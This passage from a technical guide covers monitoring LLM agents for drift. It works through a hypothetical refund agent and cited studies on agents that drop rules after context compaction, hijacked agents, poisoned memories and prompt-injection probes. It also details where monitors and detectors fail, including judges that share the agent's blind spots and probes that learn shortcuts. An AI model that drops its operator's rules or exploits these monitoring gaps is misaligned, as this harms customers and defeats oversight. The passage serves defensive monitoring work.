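| Minutes or days | Changes outside the agent, such as a provider's update | A busy agent does far more between checks than an idle one |
| Turns | Agents whose turns are of similar length | One turn may add ten words or a whole document |
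| Tokens | Problems that grow as the context fills | The count ignores what the tokens contain |
| Sessions | Work that comes in separate cases | The agent may drift long before a session ends |

The timer can start a test or apply a correction. For a timed test, the shop could copy the refund agent's context every 20 turns, disconnect the copy from the payment tool, send it a mock refund request and check whether it asks for a "yes". The hourly queries that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent to model endpoints were also timed tests. For a timed correction, the scaffold would put the confirmation rule back into the context every 20 turns without testing anything. Other timed corrections shorten the agent's history or restart it from a fixed copy.

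A timed correction doesn't depend on a test that might miss the drift, but it leaves no record that the agent had drifted. If the agent has paid two refunds without a "yes" since the last refresh, the next refresh restores the rule, but nobody learns that those two cases need review. An operator who wants complete recovery therefore also needs a test, which should run just before the scaffold restates the rule. If the scaffold restates the rule at turn 20 and tests the agent at turn 21, the test will nearly always pass because the agent has just seen the rule.

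The counter belongs in the scaffold. Compaction can delete an instruction such as "reread the refund policy every 20 turns" from the context, and even if the instruction survives, the agent may not act on it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) cites the TriggerBench benchmark, in which models were much worse at acting on a standing rule at the right moment than at retrieving a stated fact, and did worse as the context grew. The paper proposes attaching conditions, including times and events, to each stored memory and having the scaffold control when to show the model that memory.

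### How long drift lasts before a timed test catches it

Suppose a test runs every T turns, drift starts at a random point between two tests and lasts until someone corrects it, and each test catches it with probability p. The wait for the first test averages T/2. If the tests miss independently of each other, it takes 1/p tests on average to catch the drift. The agent therefore gets past 1/p − 1 tests on average, and each of these adds T turns:

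mean detection delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If the shop tests the agent every 20 turns (T = 20) and each test has a 60% chance of detecting drift (p = 0.6), the mean delay before detection is about 23 turns. A perfect test would reduce the delay to 10 turns. The shop could cut it to about 12 by either testing twice as often or improving the test to p = 0.9. The better test is usually preferable, because testing twice as often doubles the number of false alarms. If a healthy agent fails 5% of its tests, the shop gets 2.5 false alarms per 1,000 turns with T = 20 and 5 with T = 10.

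Some delays are much longer than the mean. With p = 0.6, the first three tests all miss about 6% of drifts (0.4³), and these drifts last at least 60 turns.

In practice, misses are rarely independent, because some kinds of drift are harder to catch than others. Suppose p is 0.9 for half of all drifts and 0.3 for the other half. The average is still 0.6, but the mean delay rises from 23 to 34 turns, because the hard cases add more delay than the easy ones remove. In the extreme case, a test might always catch 60% of drifts and never catch the other 40%. For example, a mock refund to a credit card cannot reveal that the agent has stopped asking for confirmation when the refund goes to a gift card. For that drift, p is 0 and the delay is infinite no matter how short the interval is. To catch it, the shop would have to vary its mock requests instead of sending the same one more often.

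The formula also applies to timed corrections if p is the chance that one correction works. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, restating the approval rule once prevented unapproved deletions in somewhat more than half of the sessions that would otherwise have had them. The experiment did not test whether a second restatement would have prevented the rest.

### How fast agents drift

The most specific figure comes from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. The simulation covered 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, each with several cooperating agents. Rath used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline, then tracked an "Agent Stability Index", a weighted average of 12 measures such as output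 similarity, tool-call order and the rate of human corrections. The index is 1 for perfect stability, and Rath counted drift as detectable once the index fell below 0.85.

Rath's median of 73 interactions is a poor basis for setting a timer. It comes from simulated agents with what Rath calls the behavioural characteristics of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rath offers the parameters on request but doesn't print them, so a reader can't tell how much of the figure is a finding and how much follows from a rate of decline built into the simulation. The method of measurement may also have influenced the figure. The index uses rolling windows of 50 interactions, and the first full window after the baseline ends at interaction 70, close to the median. However, the paper elsewhere declares drift only when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, which would put the onset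 later.

Experiments with real models show no common speed of drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. In the hardest version, an agent whose real goal was to minimise emissions had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps before switching back. The drift score was how far the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks fell below that in an undisturbed run, so 60% instead of 80% scored 0.2. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero in 240 runs, although the longest profit phase took more than 90,000 tokens.

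Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the original instruction caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length, and drift fell sharply in nearly every case. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift grew with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that agents drift more because they copy the behaviour in their context than because the original instruction is far back. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

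Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models did better on the same task. They put eight models under pressure to abandon their goal, and all except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. A timer that restarted at the handover would have left the new agent unchecked when the risk was highest. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also found that coding agents broke more of their constraints as the number of steps grew, but the number of steps had a much less consistent effect than pressure from the agents' surroundings.

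The fastest measured decline is in compliance with a formatting rule. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models debug a simulated server fault under eight such rules, which they read in a policy file at turn 2. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. The same model included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any of the rules.

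Gamage uses such curves to derive a "Safe Turn Depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%, and recommends restating the rule before then. The values are 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5. The term overstates how safe the earlier turns are, since Mistral already broke the rule in 27% of trials at turn 5. Qwen's value applies only to the trials without extra tools. With descriptions of 20 more tools in the context, Qwen obeyed the rule in 10% of trials at turn 5, so restating the rule every seven turns would be too late. None of the study's three experimental arms tests whether restating the rule works.

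Gamage's data support counting tokens rather than turns. In a regression, token count predicted failures (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸) but turn count did not (p = 0.78). The content of the tokens also mattered, since neutral padding of similar length produced only 38% of the effect of the extra tool descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Part of the decline could also be the imitation that Arike and colleagues suspected, because earlier violations stay in the context, where the model may copy them.

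Current models can work much longer without losing the task. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls and included several compactions. A language model reviewed a sample of each run's operations and judged that 96% to 100% of them served the assigned task, depending on the agent. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's figure was lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5%, and was 96.2% in the last quarter. A timer that tested more often towards the end would have tested less often when Kimi K3 was most likely to be off task.

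The few real violations that Bai and colleagues found were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. Excluding them raised Kimi K3's overall figure from 96.1% to 99.3%. This fits what Salle and colleagues found earlier, that summaries keep instructions about what to build but omit those about how to work. The shop's confirmation rule is about how to work, so the high scores are weaker evidence that an agent would keep following it.

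### Drift that follows events

A timer suits a risk that is spread evenly over time, but the risk of drift can jump within a single step. In one of Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. How long four rounds take depends on the scaffold's settings. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run with a threshold of 160,000 tokens, and 0.7 to 2 times on average with a threshold of 380,000. On average, 2.4 of the three rules against cheating were missing from the fifteenth summary, and 2.65 were missing from the thirtieth. An operator who lowers the threshold can therefore speed up the loss of rules without changing the length of the task.

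The models also lose rules at different rates, so an interval that suits one model may be much too long for another. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51.

Compacting earlier doesn't necessarily make each summary worse. Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of users' constraints survived when the context held 10,000 tokens of one kind of tool-use history, and that fewer survived as the context grew to 100,000. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often. If a rule has an independent 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

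The loss of a rule can go unnoticed for some time. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, 75 of 100 summaries dropped the approval rule, but the agent deleted emails without approval in only 28 of those 75 sessions.

Changing the model that writes the summaries or saving a note to long-term memory can have similar effects. Chen found that GLM-5.1 broke policies in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, so an operator who changes the summariser should test the agent again. If the shop's agent saves a note to long-term memory that "regular customers needn't confirm refunds", every later session that loads the note starts with the wrong rule, even if the timer ran recently.

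Changes to the product can also cause a sudden shift. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to make it less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction reduced the quality of Claude's coding, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. A weekly test could have missed the whole episode. Anthropic could run a test whenever it changes the prompt, but customers can't do this if they aren't told about the change, so a timed test is their natural fallback.

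### Fixed intervals compared with event-triggered checks

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a desired state, offers several ways to decide when to measure a system and correct it. Periodic sampling uses a fixed interval. Event-triggered sampling monitors the system and acts when the system's error crosses a limit. Self-triggered sampling uses each measurement to calculate when to take the next one. A self-triggered monitor might test an agent 5 turns after a compaction, then after 10 more and then after 20, as long as the agent keeps passing.

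*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model supervises a fast physical controller, for instance by setting its targets. The model's settings stay in force until its next call. If the controller can handle bounded disturbances and the model's errors are bounded with high probability, the whole system's remaining error is also bounded, and that bound grows with the model's errors and the interval between calls. Du and Chan present this as a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

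The analogy supports the idea that longer gaps allow larger departures, but the shop can't use it to choose an interval. Engineers can calculate a safe gap for a machine because they have equations for how fast it moves between measurements, but nobody has such equations for an agent that may lose a rule in a single compaction.

Strict event triggering requires an ongoing measurement of the error. For an agent, this means a drift signal, with all the weaknesses that a timer avoids. Context compaction is easier to use as a trigger because the scaffold performs it and can log exactly when it happens. A test triggered by that log entry needs no drift signal and runs just when a rule may have been lost from the context.

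Suppose the shop's agent compacts every 400 turns, each test has p = 0.6, and the tests miss independently. The last two columns give the mean detection delay in turns.

| Schedule | Tests per 400 turns | Rule lost in a compaction | Drift that starts at a random turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test every 20 turns | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| One test after each compaction | 1 | 267 | 467 |
| Four tests after each compaction | 4 | 11 | 211 |

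A single test after each compaction performs poorly because it misses 40% of losses, and the next test is 400 turns later. Running four tests after each compaction cuts the chance of a miss to 2.6% and outperforms testing on a timer with a fifth of the effort, provided the tests are different enough to fail independently. However, tests triggered by compaction are slow to catch drift from other causes. A sensible schedule therefore runs several tests after every logged event and uses a slower timer to catch unlogged changes.

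Corrections can also be triggered by specific events instead of elapsed time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose developers saw instructions lose influence in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. They decided against repeating the whole system prompt every few turns, which would use tokens on instructions the agent doesn't currently need. Instead, OpenDev's scaffold checks for eight conditions, such as when the agent doesn't retry a failed tool call or declares the work complete while tasks remain. It then adds a short reminder just before the next model call. Because the reminders depend on detecting these conditions, they won't help with a problem the developers did not foresee.

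### What frequent refreshes cost

Restating a rule adds few tokens to the context. The policies in Chen's experiments took about 47 tokens each, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token context. A refresh that clears the history or replaces it with a summary is riskier, because the agent may lose track of its task.

How much an agent loses from early compaction depends on the model and the task. Salle and colleagues tested agents on PaperBench, which asks them to reproduce the results of research papers. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no clear loss. Earlier compaction also did not clearly hurt GPT-5.3-Codex on ProgramBench, a programming task that leaves nearly all of the agent's progress in files. The PaperBench scores are rough because they come from three papers with two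 runs each, but they do suggest that an operator should move task state into files before scheduling frequent resets.

A refresh can also cause the drift it is meant to prevent. Rath proposes summarising an agent's history every 50 turns, which reduced drift by 52% in the simulation. But this is compaction, so it carries the same risk of losing rules. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a partial remedy in OpenDev, which writes a new summary for the model's planning step after every five messages. Each summary is written from the full history instead of the previous summary, so errors don't build up. This requires keeping the full history and paying for a model to reread it each time.

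Reminders can lose their effect when they come too often. OpenDev's developers found that the agent came to ignore a reminder that appeared at every step, and that some reminders sent it into a loop of responding to them. They now limit how many times each type can appear, with a limit of two for reminders about unfinished tasks, for example. Such a limit fits poorly with a fixed schedule, because a timer that restates a rule every 20 turns would reach a limit of two by turn 40 and have no reminders left for later turns.

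Faults in the timer can also do damage. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that cleared Claude's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour, so that the session would resume faster. The rule should have cleared the reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

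Even a timer that works as designed may fire at a bad moment. If the shop's scaffold clears the history between a customer's "yes" and the payment, the agent may ask for confirmation again. If it clears the history just after the payment, the agent may pay twice. The scaffold can avoid both errors if, once the interval ends, it waits for the agent to finish the current case before refreshing it.

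## Triggers that watch actions, rules, memory or the model's internals

An operator who checks an agent on a timer still has to choose what to measure. Text distance cannot detect a payment that the agent never mentions, so the operator can instead track the agent's actions, the rules it breaks, the memories it retrieves or the model's internal activity. Most published tests of these signals use planted attacks, so they provide stronger evidence about hijacked agents than about agents that have lost a rule.

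### The mix of actions

The scaffold carries out every tool call, so an operator can log all of them even if the model belongs to someone else. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that reads only logged runs, so it also works with closed models. The simplest signal in such a log is the share of each type of action. When the refund agent stopped asking for confirmation, the average of its messages barely changed, but one type of action disappeared from its log.

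Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, combines the mix of actions with a count of broken rules. A contract in this sense is a list of rules that a program can check. The agent must never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft one briefly if it complies again within a set number of steps. The drift score at step t is:

D(t) = 0.6 × C(t) + 0.4 × J(t)

C(t) is the weighted share of rules that the agent breaks at step t. J(t) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, between the agent's recent actions and its actions in an approved baseline session. Both lie between 0 and 1, so D(t) does too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the weights as defaults, which an operator can change.

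Suppose half of the refund agent's baseline actions are order lookups, a quarter are confirmation requests and a quarter are refunds. The agent then stops requesting confirmation, so two thirds of its actions are lookups and one third are refunds.

- The average of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.667, 0, 0.333) is (0.583, 0.125, 0.292).
- The two distributions lie 0.083 and 0.193 bits from that average, so J = 0.138.
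- The contract has five equally weighted rules and an unconfirmed refund breaks one of them, so C = 0.2.
- D = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.138 = 0.175.

At the next step the agent looks up an order, which breaks no rule, and D falls to 0.055. A trigger that checks D only occasionally could miss the violation. In a longer contract, with 50 rules instead of five, the same unconfirmed refund would add only 0.012 to the score. Bhardwaj's framework avoids this dilution for hard rules because it counts a single violation as a breach, whatever the value of D.

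Bhardwaj calls rule violations a lagging indicator and the mix of actions a leading one, since the mix can shift before the agent breaks a rule. This would hold for an agent that gradually stopped looking up orders and only later paid a wrong refund. In the example, however, the rule violation shows up before the shift in the mix, because the first unconfirmed refund raises C immediately, while J covers a window of recent actions and reaches 0.138 only after many more actions.

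The original tests covered 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. As Bhardwaj and colleagues later acknowledged, an agent without a contract cannot report such violations, so its count is close to zero by construction. The result shows that rule checks find violations, but not that this score works better than another detector.

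A healthy agent's behaviour also varies between runs. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' behaviour, compared repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs' action probabilities was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step. Over whole runs, it averaged 0.18 on a tool-use benchmark and 0.46 in a simulated household. The shop's 0.138 is below both whole-run averages, so an alarm based on one conversation would be unreliable. Pooling many conversations should reduce the noise.

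### The right tools and the wrong customers

Suppose Ahmed and Baker both ask for refunds. The agent looks up each order twice, once to find it and once to check the amount, gets a "yes" from each customer, and then pays Ahmed's refund to Baker and Baker's to Ahmed. It has made four lookups, two requests for confirmation and two refunds, which matches the baseline mix, so J is 0. If no rule in the contract compares the recipient with the order, C is also 0, and the drift score is 0 despite the swapped refunds.

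More detailed measures of tool use catch some such errors. Rath's Agent Stability Index tracks the order of tool calls by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. This would reveal an agent that paid first and asked afterwards. The index also compares the values the agent passes to each tool, so it would probably detect a rise in the typical refund from $40 to $400. It would still miss the swap between Ahmed and Baker, because the same two names and amounts appear in the log.

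The reliable check here is a rule that the recipient of a refund must be the customer who placed the order. A program with access to the tool's arguments and the order database can enforce it exactly. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) tested similar deterministic checks on 45 synthetic tool calls. They caught all 35 unsafe calls and blocked none of the 10 safe ones. These checks compare a call with an approved description of the tool, including who may use it and what inputs it accepts. They do not cover a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same, such as a payment service that starts treating "amount" as cents instead of dollars. More importantly, as Hafez and colleagues point out, rule checks miss any problem that nobody declared in advance.

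Trained detectors are meant to find undeclared problems by learning what bad runs look like. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several of them on synthetic runs, some of which an attacker had redirected. One detector used tool counts and ten other features, such as the length of the run, and had an AUC of 0.879. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, however, only 7.6% of its alerts are correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts varied between 3.9% and 11.7% when only the mix of harmless sessions changed.

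These detectors also depend on familiar tools. When fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test used tools from the training data, detectors that had ranked best fell behind the others, because the unfamiliar tools produced inputs that training had not covered. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely removed this reversal. It would not be enough to make the detectors work on other benchmarks, since no detector trained on the synthetic runs did better than chance on recorded runs from AgentDojo (AUC 0.47 to 0.52). One of the same designs reached an AUC of 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues both trained and tested it on AgentDojo. If the shop adds a store-credit tool, it should therefore expect to retrain and retest such a detector.

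### Judgement by a second model

A second language model can judge whether the agent is still doing its job. Each check requires the transcript of the run and the rules, and adds a model call that typically takes about a second. The second model can detect that the name on a refund differs from the name on the order even if nobody wrote a rule about it, provided both names are in the transcript.

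A judge can score each step separately or the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps so far. Suppose a customer asks for a refund for a broken kettle. The agent offers a repair, then a discount on a newer kettle, and finally takes payment for the newer one. Each step follows naturally from the one before, so the judge has to compare the whole trajectory with the original request to see that the agent charged the customer instead of giving a refund.

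*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduced the Intent Drift Score in 2025 to measure this kind of departure. The score is calculated with a formula, rather than assigned by a judge, from semantic, structural and temporal signals in the conversation. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, and it identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures of word overlap. A correlation of 0.82 accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the ratings, but it does not determine how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

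The Intent Drift Score is also prefix-monotone, meaning it can move in only one direction as the conversation grows. An alarm based on it will not switch on and off repeatedly. But if drift raises the score, nothing the agent does afterwards can lower it, so an operator would have to start a new score after the correction to check for recovery.

A judge can also grade answers to test questions. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots of a 1,242-turn Claude Code session at 12 points and asked a model the same 25 questions at each one. A judge then rated how much the answers still sounded like an assistant, from 0 to 3. Across 23 models, the average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points. This procedure resembles the timed test on a copy of the refund agent's context, but it measures the agent's manner, so it could miss an agent that still sounds like an assistant while paying refunds without a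 "yes".

The question given to the judge matters as much as the transcript. AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor, shows a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. A refund issued without confirmation would probably pass, because the customer asked for a refund. To catch it, the shop would have to include its confirmation rule in the question.

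AlignmentCheck transferred to AgentDojo, where the trained detectors had failed. Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.930 with an open Llama model as the judge. But if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, the monitor's own rule, which flags a run if any step looks suspicious, would still produce about nine false alerts for every true one. One likely reason is that a long run gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it flags about 18% of harmless 20-step runs.

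### A monitor that shares the agent's model

The easiest judge to set up is often another copy of the agent's own model. An experiment from August 2026 suggests such a judge may share the agent's blind spots. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code scored each agent's result. The first agent always used the model mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model in a third of the missions, a smaller model from the same company in another third, and a different company's model in the rest.

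When both agents were copies of one model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second failed 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. At least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those (90.0%).

For a monitor, the most relevant number is how often the second agent succeeded where the first had failed. The published counts give these shares:

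| Second agent's model | Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed | Second agent succeeded, as a share of the first agent's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| Smaller model, same company | 73.6% | 2.8% |
| Different company's model | 79.4% | 12.7% |

The smaller model's failures overlap least with the first agent's, but it is the worst backup. The overlap is low mainly because the smaller model failed many missions that the first agent completed, and it completed hardly any that the first agent failed. Choosing a different model for the monitor therefore helps only if that model is good enough at the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that failures were most strongly associated between two copies of the same model, even after allowing for different failure rates. Choosing a different model from another company, rather than from the same one, made no consistent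 difference.

The experiment tested a handoff rather than a drift monitor. The second agent received the first agent's output and had to do its own part of the work, so a mistake by the first could cause the second to fail. This cannot fully explain the association between the agents' failures, which also appeared in smaller tests where the agents worked separately. In one of these, two copies of the model never saw each other's output, yet both failed in 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed. Neither this test nor the handoff experiment asked an agent to find errors, and checking a refund against a policy may be easier than processing it correctly.

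How well a monitor works when it shares the agent's model also depends on what caused the drift. If the refund agent lost the confirmation rule in a compaction, a second copy of the model with the rule in its context has a good chance of catching the violation. Chen's results support this, since GLM-5.1 obeyed policies whenever they were visible. Sharing a model is a much greater weakness when the agent misunderstands the rule, because the monitor may misunderstand it in the same way. An unannounced update from the provider could also change both at once.

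### Tracing a change to one memory

A judge may detect that the agent has stopped asking for confirmation but be unable to identify the cause. If the agent retrieves several notes from long-term memory before acting, the operator needs to know which one to remove. A note's wording and relevance to the task don't reliably show its effect, because a note that redirects a payment may look ordinary, and a strange one may have no effect.

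Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, estimate each memory's effect by changing it and rerunning the agent. The procedure has an offline stage and an online one:

1. Restore a recorded run to the moment just before an action.
2. Continue the run with the original memories.
3. Continue it again with one memory neutralised. A language model rewrites that memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction and keep the useful facts.
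4. Record whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a policy violation disappeared and whether a failed task now succeeded.
5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority answer to each question.
6. Train a small language model to predict the four answers from what the agent has before it acts.
7. In live use, take the highest of the four predicted probabilities as the memory's risk, and rewrite the memory if the risk reaches a threshold.

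Suppose the shop's agent retrieves the false note "regular customers needn't confirm refunds". With the original note it pays immediately, and with a neutralised note it asks for confirmation first. The action changed and a violation disappeared, but there was no attacker and the customer got the refund either way, so the four answers are (1, 0, 1, 0). Steps 1 to 5 require an environment where the operator can safely replay tool calls. Live use requires control of the memory store but no access to the agent's weights, and one tested agent used the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna.

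With that agent, DriftGuard had AUCs of 0.939, 0.941 and 0.833 on three collections of poisoned memories. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples in its prompt, had 0.805, 0.847 and 0.729. To check whether DriftGuard uses the agent's situation or only the memory's wording, Pan and colleagues shuffled the record of earlier steps. Average precision, which summarises the share of flagged memories that are truly harmful across all thresholds, fell from 0.61 to 0.39 on one collection.

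The hardest collection better shows how much work is left for staff. Only about 4% of its memories caused drift. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard caught 55% of the harmful ones. It would therefore flag about 23 harmful and 96 harmless memories in every 1,000. These false alarms are less serious than they would be if a person had to read them, because DriftGuard rewrites flagged memories automatically and tries to preserve their useful content.

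On one benchmark, dormant instructions planted in memory succeeded in 77% of runs without a defence and 3% with DriftGuard running live. The agent's task success rose from 12% to 56%. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting, compared with 6.2 seconds for the next-fastest defence. Replaying the run for every memory would have taken roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

All of these tests used planted memories, so they do not show how well DriftGuard finds an agent's own mistaken notes. DriftGuard changes only one memory at a time when it gathers its training data, so it does not capture interactions between memories, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If two notes both excuse regular customers from confirming, the agent still pays immediately when either one is neutralised, so both look harmless. DriftGuard also cannot find a cause outside memory, such as a rule that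 compaction deleted from the context.

### Reading the model's internals

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information that the reply does not. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, these internal states separated failed runs from successful ones much better than text distance did.

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find one. For a trait such as flattery, a program writes prompts that elicit flattering and non-flattering replies, averages the activations for each group and subtracts the non-flattering average from the flattering one. If the averages are (5, 2) for flattering replies and (1, 2) for non-flattering ones, the persona vector is (4, 0), so only the first number of an activation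 matters. A new activation of (4, 7) has a component of 4 along this direction, which is closer to the flattering average of 5 than to the non-flattering average of 1.

The monitor can take this measurement after the model has read the prompt but before it writes anything. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an operator could therefore flag a shift before the reply exists, which is impossible with any measure of the reply's text. Anthropic demonstrated the method on two small open models, mainly for malice, flattery and making up facts, all of which differ from forgetting to ask for a "yes".

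*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more general measure. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and computed the direction from the average character to the model's default assistant persona. Movement away from that persona predicted harmful or bizarre replies. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature caused such movement, whereas coding and other bounded tasks kept the models near their default. The measure may therefore stay normal for a task agent that has lost a rule. *ContextEcho*'s judge did find changes of manner in long coding work, but that study used other models and a much longer session, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

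Other detectors look for a change of task. TaskTracker, a method from 2025, compares a model's activations before and after the model reads outside material such as a web page. A large difference can mean that the material contained an instruction and the model has taken on a new task. A simpler method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to distinguish contexts with injected instructions from those without.

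High scores for such probes can be misleading. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes on six open models in AgentDojo's simulated applications. Standard probes had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on the usual test, but a classifier that used only text lengths and position in the conversation reached 0.91 to 0.98. Injections in the test came at predictable moments and made the text longer, so a probe could score well without recognising an injection.

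Kale and Vishwanath then added harmless examples that matched the attacks in position or formatting. The table gives the median share of cases that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
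| Harmless text in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, retraining removed most false alarms with almost no loss of detections. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks at that threshold. A team deploying the probe in a new product would need to recalibrate the threshold on that product's normal traffic.

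Even a perfect injection probe detects only whether the agent has read an injected instruction, so it may flag an attack that the agent then ignores. It also can't detect that a summary has dropped the confirmation rule, because no foreign instruction has entered the context.

Users of closed models cannot apply any of these methods, because providers return the model's output but not its activations. The provider can, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. The shop would then depend on the provider to decide what to detect and whether to report it. The shop could run the same transcript through an open model and read that model's activations, but the open model may process the text differently from the agent.

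### Access, cost and blind spots

The overhead listed below is for live use only. It excludes the work of writing rules, collecting examples and training detectors, which is often greater.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost in use | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance | Messages | One embedding per message | Actions that the messages do not reveal |
| Mix of actions | Log of tool calls | Under 10 milliseconds per action in Bhardwaj's system | The right tools used on the wrong customers |
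| Rule checks | Tool arguments, conversation and business records | Very little computing | Harm that no rule covers |
| Second model as judge | Transcript and rules | About a second per check | Mistakes the judge shares with the agent, and facts missing from the transcript |
| Memory attribution | Memory store, plus a replayable environment for training | 1.5 seconds per task for DriftGuard | Memories that cause harm together, and causes outside memory |
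| Activations | The model's internal numbers | Very little, because the model computes them anyway | Changes that the probe's training did not cover |

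## Setting the baseline and threshold, and testing the detector

To turn a signal into a detector, the operator has to choose a baseline to compare it with and a threshold for how large a difference should raise an alarm. The threshold matters because drift is rare, so even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms. Statistical methods reduce the number of false alarms, but their assumptions often don't hold for agents. The operator therefore also has to introduce some drift deliberately and check that the detector finds it.

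### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | In the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sessions | A month of conversations that staff have read | Goes out of date as customers and products change |
| Fixed test tasks | 200 mock requests with known correct outcomes | Covers only those requests |
| Written specification | "No refund without a prior 'yes'" | Covers only problems that somebody anticipated |
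| Reference model | The approved version, answering the same prompts | Costs a second run and ends if the provider retires that version |

Operators can check whether an agent's behavior is correct by comparing it with a specification or by using a test task with a known correct outcome. Comparing it with approved sessions or a reference model shows only that something has changed. Operators can combine a specification with approved sessions, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do in their drift score.

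A reference model receives the same prompts as the current model, so a change in what customers ask does not look like drift. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that sends each prompt to the approved model and the current one, scores both replies for a behaviour such as toxicity, and compares the scores.

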